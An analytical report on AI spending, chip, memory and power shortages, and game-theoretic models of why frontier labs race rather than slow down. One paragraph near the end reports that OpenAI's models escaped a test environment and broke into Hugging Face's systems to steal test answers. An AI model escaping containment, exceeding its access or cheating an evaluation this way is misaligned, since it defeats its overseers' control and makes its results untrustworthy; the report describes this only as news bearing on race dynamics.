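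Price competition makes it harder for revenue to repay the spending. Dina reports that OpenAI's growth in the third quarter came partly from "aggressive price cuts". At Anthropic, price reductions and discounts lowered revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, to $5.4 billion, according to Nolan.

Zitron also estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of Nvidia's chips are in warehouses or in data centers still waiting for power. At 30% annual improvement, a chip that waits a year loses almost a quarter of its competitive value before it earns anything, so the idle stock could be losing $45 billion to $70 billion in value a year. The idle stock also makes Nvidia's sales weaker evidence that people want AI services. But it doesn't show that customers are lacking, because the chips are idle for want of electricity, and Zitron himself says that any capacity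 that comes online finds a buyer immediately.

### The case that revenue will grow enough

The optimists' best evidence is Anthropic. Its revenue rose 14-fold in the first half of 2026, to $16.3 billion, and its operations produced more cash than it spent on equipment. Tully highlights its revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If Epoch AI's figure for the computing bill covers the same costs, this fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, as Anthropic rented expensive short-term capacity that it hopes to replace with cheaper long-term capacity.

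Anthropic's customer base also weakens the complaint about concentration. More than 11,900 customers now pay it at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. A cloud company that rents computing capacity to Anthropic is dealing with a single customer, but thousands of businesses increasingly fund that customer's payments.

The large cloud companies could also find other customers, at least for now. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud were all short of capacity in October, according to Sean's *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (2026). The Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees limited near-term risk to these companies from their contracts with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies that mainly rent out computing power, such as the neoclouds, would be more exposed if the shortage eased.

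The $2.7 trillion also looks less extreme when compared with wages than with current spending on software. It equals $10,000 a year for each of 270 million workers, or the full cost of 27 million workers at $100,000 each. An employer might pay $10,000 for a system that does a third of the work of an employee who costs $100,000. Ferguson cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% in the three years after ChatGPT's release, or by 16% after controlling for other factors. Critics say Brynjolfsson hasn't separated the effect of AI from other causes, such as interest rates.

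Even if AI replaces a lot of labor, AI companies may not receive most of the savings. If three developers offer equally good systems, an employer who saves $50,000 by using one will pay only what the cheapest developer charges. AI's success could also harm the whole economy, including investors. Ferguson describes a scenario by the firm Citrini Research in which AI works so well that unemployment passes 10% by June 2028, displaced workers spend less, and the stock market falls by 38%.

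The evidence on both sides is inconclusive. The two developers' combined revenue grew by 47% in the latest quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple it in a year, so assuming a yearly doubling already allows for a large slowdown. But the doubling has to continue for about four years, and Anthropic has warned investors that the growth of its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Repaying the top of Ferguson's range looks possible, though a bad year or two could prevent it.

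### Why falling prices help and hurt

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a steeper fall than the average.

If customers buy a task 100 million times a year at $1 each, revenue is $100 million. If competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to about 8 cents next year, and customers must buy 1.3 billion tasks to keep revenue the same. That seems unlikely for some work, because a company has only so many invoices to process. For other work, a lower price creates new uses. A programmer who could afford one AI agent at $1 a task might run dozens at 8 cents and keep the best result.

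Falling costs help a developer as long as it doesn't have to pass the savings on to customers. Anthropic's figures suggest that its prices have fallen much more slowly than costs. A 13-fold fall over a year means prices drop by almost half every quarter, but the $600 million of reductions and discounts was only about 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been. This is probably because customers keep moving to better models and pay similar prices for more ability.

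A developer can charge such prices only while its models are better than the alternatives. If rivals can match today's best model for a thirteenth of the cost a year from now, they can soon undercut any developer that stops improving. Developers must therefore keep paying for research just to maintain their revenue, which makes the competition more expensive and gives each company another reason not to slow down.

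More efficient software also has mixed effects for data center owners. They sell computing time, so when software needs less of it per task, rents avoid falling only if customers want many more tasks. (The same gains would let developers make more progress under a limit on compute.) An owner with decades-long loans bears the risk of falling rents for much longer than a developer that can reprice its models every few months.

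### Whether a crash would end the race

A crash would probably slow the race without ending it, because a company can go bankrupt while its chips remain worth running. An H100 rented out constantly at $2 an hour earns about $17,500 a year. A chip in Colossus draws around 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and that electricity costs about $1,050 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rent could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity, but it would be far too low to repay the roughly $35,000 per chip that the system cost.

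A new owner would also need much less revenue. If lenders sold the $9 trillion build-out for 20 cents on the dollar, the buyers would have to recover $1.8 trillion. To do that over five more years of use and earn a 10% return, they would need $540 billion a year before running costs, instead of $2.7 trillion. The original investors would have lost $7.2 trillion, but the machines could still do the same work.

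The effect of a crash on research would depend on the kind of crash. If investors stopped funding developers while customers kept buying, developers would have to cover their spending from revenue. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, so it could save most quickly by cutting research. Progress toward superintelligence would then slow even if every chip stayed in use.

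If customers left instead, Google and other companies with profitable older businesses could use the spare chips for research at a fraction of the earlier cost. OpenAI would not necessarily fail at once, since it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. In both kinds of crash, orders for new chips would drop, so growth in computing power would slow more than the use of computing power.

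Governments could also keep funding AI after investors stop, because a state that wants AI for national power doesn't need customers or a 10% return. Ferguson quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent: "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." A government wouldn't have to replace all private spending. The leading AI supercomputer of 2030 may cost $200 billion, which is about a fifth of yearly US defense spending.

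Congress would have to approve money on that scale, and helping AI companies might be unpopular. Ferguson cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's rapid development and 76% wanted regulation. But a crash that began in American credit markets would probably hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. If China then began to catch up, Washington would have a strong reason to pay. The government could end up funding AI development that companies and voters had hoped a lack of money would slow.

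## Chips, memory, electricity and local opposition as limits

Computing power can grow only as fast as factories make chips and builders find sites with the electricity to run them, whether the money comes from investors or a government. For now, these physical limits seem tighter than the financial one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes, in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

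### How fast computing power is growing

Sales of computing power grew sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI explains that 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the slowdown doesn't prove that factories have reached a limit. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

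In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year. This is higher than the 2.5-fold figure for new chip sales mostly because the two figures measure capacity differently. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, while the index behind the 4.6-fold estimate also includes memory and the links between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The 4.6-fold estimate also covers all chips sold to date, but this explains little of the gap, because the total stock of compute, counted in 8-bit operations, grew only 2.6-fold over the same year.

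Memory speed limits how fast a model can answer, because the model writes one small piece at a time and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second needs 25 milliseconds for each pass, and one that reads 8 terabytes a second needs 12.5, even if both do arithmetic equally fast. Memory capacity matters too, because agents work with long texts, which take up more memory. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as its older H200, so recent chips have improved more at running agents than at arithmetic.

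Much of the growth in computing power comes from better chips rather than more of them. In its study of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about a third more than the 4.5 million it sold in 2025. Those chips would have as much computing power as 23 million H100s, which is more than that of all the AI chips sold by all chipmakers by the end of 2025. A shortage of parts therefore limits the number of chips much more than it limits computing power.

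### Chip factories and memory

An AI chip contains logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

The main shortage in AI chip components has shifted from packaging to memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging was the bottleneck from late 2024 until TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) then became scarce, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. The four leading American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and two-thirds of the increase went to memory. All three memory makers have effectively sold out. Large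 customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

Nvidia has also looked for more memory suppliers. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that Nvidia approved three makers of the next generation of HBM in June, after relying almost entirely on SK Hynix. Early estimates still put SK Hynix's share of the memory for Rubin chips at 60–70%, and approving more suppliers doesn't by itself add manufacturing capacity.

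According to the market researcher IDC (2025), memory makers have so far served AI largely by moving production away from consumer devices. IDC expected the total supply of DRAM, the memory used in HBM, phones and computers, to grow only 16% in 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI's Hunger For Memory Chips Could Shrink Smartphone and PC Sales*. AI now takes about half of the available capacity. If supply grew by another 16% and every other buyer got none, AI companies would get about 2.3 times as much memory as they do now. After that, their supply could grow no faster than total production.

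Logic dies are easier to get because AI companies can outbid other customers. The four designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. Makers of phones, computers and networking equipment bought most of the rest. If AI designers doubled their use every year and total production stayed the same, they would need almost all of it after three years. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Rubin uses a newer manufacturing process.

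A shortage of EUV machines could limit production of both logic and memory chips. Only ASML makes these machines, so if an AI company pays for one at SK Hynix, TSMC may have to wait longer for its own.

### Who goes without memory

Phone and computer buyers are already paying for the memory shortage. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports IDC's latest forecast that the average phone price will rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682, an increase of about half in two years. IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the first annual total below a billion since 2012. It expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027. It also expects PC shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, and PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027.

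A year earlier, IDC's pessimistic scenarios for 2026 had phone shipments falling by only 5.2% and PC shipments by 8.9%. In August, it forecast a 16.7% drop in phone shipments (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). That now looks slightly too gloomy for 2026, but IDC has since cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones.

IDC expects the memory shortage to ease only in the second half of 2028, because new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. Some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030. Even a fall in AI demand might not help quickly. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound in that case.

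### Electricity and construction

The largest AI data center in operation is Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Cooling and other equipment add roughly a fifth to the total at a hyperscaler's site. Companies plan to expand two of these three sites and are building others that are larger still:

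| Data center | Planned power for computing (megawatts) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |

These are estimates, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

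Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single data center site has doubled every ten months. If that continued from New Carlisle's present size, the largest site would have about 3,900 megawatts by spring 2028. Fairwater is due to reach its full size around then, with only 2,263 megawatts. Growth from New Carlisle's present size to Fairwater's full size would mean a doubling every 17 months. Another company could still overtake Fairwater, because the largest data centers can go from empty land to operation in under two years, but it would have to start soon. Companies can also spread their computing across several sites, so slower growth in the largest site doesn't necessarily slow growth in the total.

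According to Epoch AI, computing power at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than its electricity supply has grown. The two growth rates imply that each megawatt supports about 40% more computing every year. Abilene already has about a million H100-equivalents, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle, despite having less power (Epoch AI, *AI data centers updates*). At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, all the chips Nvidia is producing in 2026 would need almost 19 gigawatts, or about 18 times New Carlisle's current capacity. Rubin chips should lower that requirement somewhat.

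Finding that much power is difficult. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a February report in which the research firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data center projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity showed no signs of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Axios lists limited power, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition among the causes.

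Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. The largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 rely entirely on off-grid power, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Others combine a grid connection with on-site generators. Developers are also looking outside North America, whose share of planned power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64%, while the share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Total proposed power stayed at about the record level of 2025, but proposing a project costs little, and many of these may never open.

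The supply of skilled workers, which Ferguson lists as a constraint, also grows slowly. An American electrician usually trains for four or five years, so someone who starts an apprenticeship today will qualify after companies have finished every site in the table. Until then, data center builders must hire electricians away from other projects by paying more. As with memory, AI companies can usually afford to outbid other employers, so housing and factory construction may suffer first.

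### Local opposition

The research firm Data Center Watch counts American data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It found 48 in 2025, worth at least $156 billion in total, and its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* lists lawsuits and moratoria among the causes. In the first three months of 2026, it found at least 75, worth about $130 billion (*Q1 2026*). The number of active opposition groups more than doubled to 833, and they now operate in 49 states.

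One developer gave up a planned 250-megawatt data center after local officials changed the zoning rules. Fortune (2026) reports that residents had protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings because they worried about water, air quality and their utility bills. With chips as efficient as Abilene's, the site could have held up to 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than Colossus had in early 2025.

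A moratorium suspends new permits, usually for a fixed time. A one-year moratorium adds a year to a project that might take only 12 to 18 months to build. If a single county adopts one, the developer can try the next county, but if the whole state does, the developer must wait or leave the state. State legislatures added to the uncertainty in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch, so developers can't be sure that today's rules will still apply when they are ready to build.

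The totals overstate how much computing power opponents have prevented, because they include delayed projects that may still open, and a developer that loses one site can look for another. The average project in the 2026 count was also worth only about $1.7 billion, half as much as in 2025, while New Carlisle has cost an estimated $39 billion so far. Opponents have therefore mostly disrupted projects much smaller than the leading AI sites, although the count may include a few large ones. Opposition will matter more if it keeps spreading, because developers will find fewer communities willing to accept them.

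### Which input runs short first

In the United States, memory and electricity are both scarce, and it's hard to say which matters more. Zitron's estimate that $200 billion to $300 billion of Nvidia chips are in storage or waiting for power would suggest that electricity is the tighter limit, but the estimate looks too high. At Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 for a B300, it would mean 5 million to 7.5 million idle chips, about as many as Nvidia produces in a year. It still looks too high after allowing for the money that probably went to other equipment. Data center operators are also adding power quickly. Abilene and Anthropic's Lake Mariner gained a combined 374 megawatts on October 31 and November 1, according to Epoch AI's log.

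Memory seems to be a tighter limit on total American computing power than electricity or building permits until 2027 or 2028, even if some companies already have chips they can't power. Once the memory makers expand production, electricity and permits will probably matter more.

China also runs short of memory first, but at a far lower level of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Only about 240,000 of them would use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the total would use slower memory, and the rest would use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

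More memory wouldn't be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from almost three times to nine. Together, these ratios imply that Nvidia's lead in total computing power would fall by only about half, from a little over 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

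The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. That seems exaggerated, because a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is producing this year. The Council warns more convincingly that if the United States allowed China to buy three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce until at least 2028. China's shortage therefore depends partly on American policy, which could change much faster than factories can expand.

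Electricity is a much smaller problem in China. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It uses about 2.6 times as much power per unit of computing as Abilene does. Even so, at that rate all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, about a tenth of what Nvidia's chips would need at Abilene's rate. China's position could improve quickly if it learns to make advanced chips after 2030 while American developers still struggle to find power.

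None of these shortages is likely to stop growth in either country. If sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would still rise about sixfold in two years. The leading developers can also keep taking a larger share, as OpenAI did in 2025, when its computing power rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If demand from agents exceeds supply, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. Developers would also work harder on efficiency, which would recover some of the lost growth.

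The clearest exception is Taiwan, where a war or blockade that closed TSMC's factories would halt most production of new AI chips within months. Companies could keep running the chips they already had. The United States would start with far more of these than China, since it has about 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 and China has about 10%.

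## Why no competitor slows down alone

Shortages of money and resources will probably not stop the race in the next few years, so a slower pace would have to be a choice. Several heads of AI companies say they want a slower pace, but all of their companies keep building. The usual explanation is that a company keeps most of the gain from its own speed but bears only part of the danger.

Suppose moving faster earns a company $10 billion and adds $15 billion in expected losses, which three companies share equally. The company gains $10 billion and bears $5 billion of the losses, so it speeds up. If all three do the same, each gains $10 billion and loses $15 billion. A catastrophe would also harm people outside the industry, and no company counts their losses unless the law or its conscience makes it do so.

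### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

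A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the losing team, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Assume that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

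s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% risk. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions, while five still run a 60% risk.

In this model, the risk is higher when teams know about capabilities. If they know their own, or everyone's, the risk in the same example rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one ahead by 0.1 chooses 0.1.

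In this model, the teams choose once and cannot react to each other, and the first AI determines the whole outcome. Later models relax one or both of these assumptions.

### Three labs and a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster labs would go when competing than under a common rule. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research shortens the period, while safety research builds knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

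The labs share the danger, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all of them. Some of the danger comes from having a capable model in use, and this part builds up every month. The rest comes from each step up in capability. If the labs go slower, they know more about safety when they reach each level, but they also spend longer there, which adds to the danger from use.

If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. When three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance, while a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance.

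In Gan's results, three racing labs put half of their compute into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint value would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 5.8%. The table shows these and other cases.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
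|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |

The 69-month rule comes close to a ban. Labs would use 0.06% of their compute for capability research, less than one-eight-hundredth of what they use when racing, and would still finish because their total compute doubles every six months. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would leave the probability of catastrophe at 47%, achieving about 40% of the reduction from the 69-month rule. A delay of about three years, as in the case where speed doesn't affect the prize, would achieve about 90% of it.

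The gap between racing and the common rule comes from what a lab demands in return for one more month of delay. Under the common rule, a month is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard of the takeoff period by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting the money later. (Hazard adds up over time: 1% a month for a year gives a total of 12%, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe.) A racing lab demands 8.3 points, because

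hurdle = number of labs × discount rate + contest sensitivity × number of rivals × prize share

The discount rate is 0.25% a month, so the first term is 0.75 points for three labs. It is three times the common rule's hurdle because each lab counts only a third of the danger it causes. The second term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 points, and reflects the better odds of winning. (The contest sensitivity of 0.075 means that a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and the prize makes up half the industry's total value.)

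Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability. If each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, doing so would close only 39% of the gap. The contest and the uncounted danger reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take bigger risks for the same prize.

### What one lab gains or loses by slowing

If one lab cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% while its two rivals remain free to choose, they cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a little over a quarter of the reduction that all three could achieve together. This is a considerable improvement for the world, but it leaves the lab that slowed down worse off.

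Gan's formula for a lab's expected value shows what a lab loses by slowing down alone. It multiplies the chance of survival by a discount for late arrival, and then by the sum of the lab's business value and its chance of the prize. The last column below gives the result for each case, in units of the business that each surviving lab keeps. A lab that slows uses 0.06% of its compute for capability research.

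| This lab | Its two rivals | Catastrophe probability | Expected value to this lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Race | 75% | 0.48 |
| Slows | Race | 57% | 0.38 |
| Races | Slow | about 40% | 2.24 |
| Slows | Slow | 5.8% | 1.59 |

Each of the three labs does better by racing, whatever the others do, yet all three would be worth more than three times as much if they all slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If one lab slows alone, its chance of winning drops from one in three to about 1%. Its rivals' expected value more than doubles, because they face less danger and one fewer serious competitor.

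Adding labs makes the problem worse. Each new lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and, in the main version of the model, means that each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger. Gan also tried a version in which every additional lab brings its own danger. In that version, each lab may do less research as more labs join, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, from one to five.

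These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan then set the contest sensitivity so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, which makes that share an assumption of the model rather than a result. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. At probabilities below about 12%, labs that ignored the prize would still put more than half their compute into capability research.

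The real split of compute between paying customers and other uses is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, close to the model's 45%. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

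A more serious weakness is that the model assigns no value to serving customers. Four racing labs put 95% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves none for products they could sell. Real developers need revenue to pay for their chips, so they could not race this hard for long unless investors funded them. Each lab in the model also chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot respond when a rival slows down or speeds up.

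### When rivals can restrain each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it usually becomes more likely the further the firm gets ahead of safety research.

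Suppose profits grow 4% a month when both firms race, and safety advances at half the firms' full speed. If both firms only keep pace with safety, their profits grow 2% a month and they face no danger. Both do better than they would by racing if racing carries the equivalent of a steady risk of more than 2% a month.

For restraint to hold, each firm must also expect the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a firm gains by pausing even if the other would continue. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, because each firm will race if it expects its rival to race and hold back if it expects restraint. The leader holds back by waiting until either safety or its rival catches up, while the rival continues at full speed.

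The middle case is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm wants to break an agreement if it trusts the other to keep it, so reliable information about the rival might be enough to sustain the agreement. In Gan's model, each lab would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge even if all the others kept it, so an agreement would need penalties.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint becomes harder when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close behind can only frighten them. If companies can keep adjusting, the same knowledge lets them match each other's restraint.

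*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about high risk. Suppose a company expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system regardless of what it does, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. If it stays out, it still faces that risk and wins nothing, whereas joining gives it a chance at the prize for much the same risk. Because the risk barely depends on its choice, even a far worse catastrophe would not deter the company. As the potential harm grows, companies deploy at an expected loss in more situations.

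These two papers differ mainly on whether a company can reduce the danger by holding back. It can if it is the leader, or if its rival is likely to stop as well. With many competitors at about the same level, someone else will probably go ahead, so the more pessimistic model fits better.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar dividing line in the number of firms. Firms can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, if fewer than a critical number are racing, but above that number they keep racing even though they expect to lose. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it "may as well participate".

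These results also complicate the case for limiting compute. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work without falling behind. A limit on all of a company's compute could therefore make AGI less safe if the company cut safety work first. A limit on capability research alone would avoid this problem, but someone would have to distinguish capability research from safety research.

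Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan that one company can get its competitors to slow down. They expect this to happen if the company can convincingly commit to going slower. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others do too only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times that business. If the prize is smaller, the other labs speed up.

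### What the companies say and what they have signed

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

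*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signers from that day, has 1,134 names, almost a quarter of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

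Ordinary employees signed less often. According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which uses employee numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, while xAI was the most conspicuous absence.

OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. So a company can slow down alone, at least briefly, when the danger comes from its own model and threatens its reputation, but it has much less reason to do so when most of the harm would fall on others.

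In September, Amodei went further and called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that the heads of two rival companies support him, and Fudenberg and Koh list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter. Their companies have not reduced spending. Anthropic's commitments alone come to about $895 billion.

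Some critics think the statement was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, complained that it was "softpedaling" a real chance of destroying civilization. Others suspect that the companies want rules that would protect them from new competitors. But a company can sincerely want a common limit while racing without one, and all the models above predict this under some conditions. It can also want the limit partly to keep newcomers out. Public statements cannot show how much each motive matters.

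Some evidence from simulations suggests that what AI companies say about safety is a poor guide to what they do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarizes 43 games held between 2020 and 2024 in which people played governments and AI companies. The companies usually stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Deception was common even after players agreed to slow down. The evidence is weak because it consists of the organizers' impressions of people following the rules of a game.

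On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended), in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
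- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

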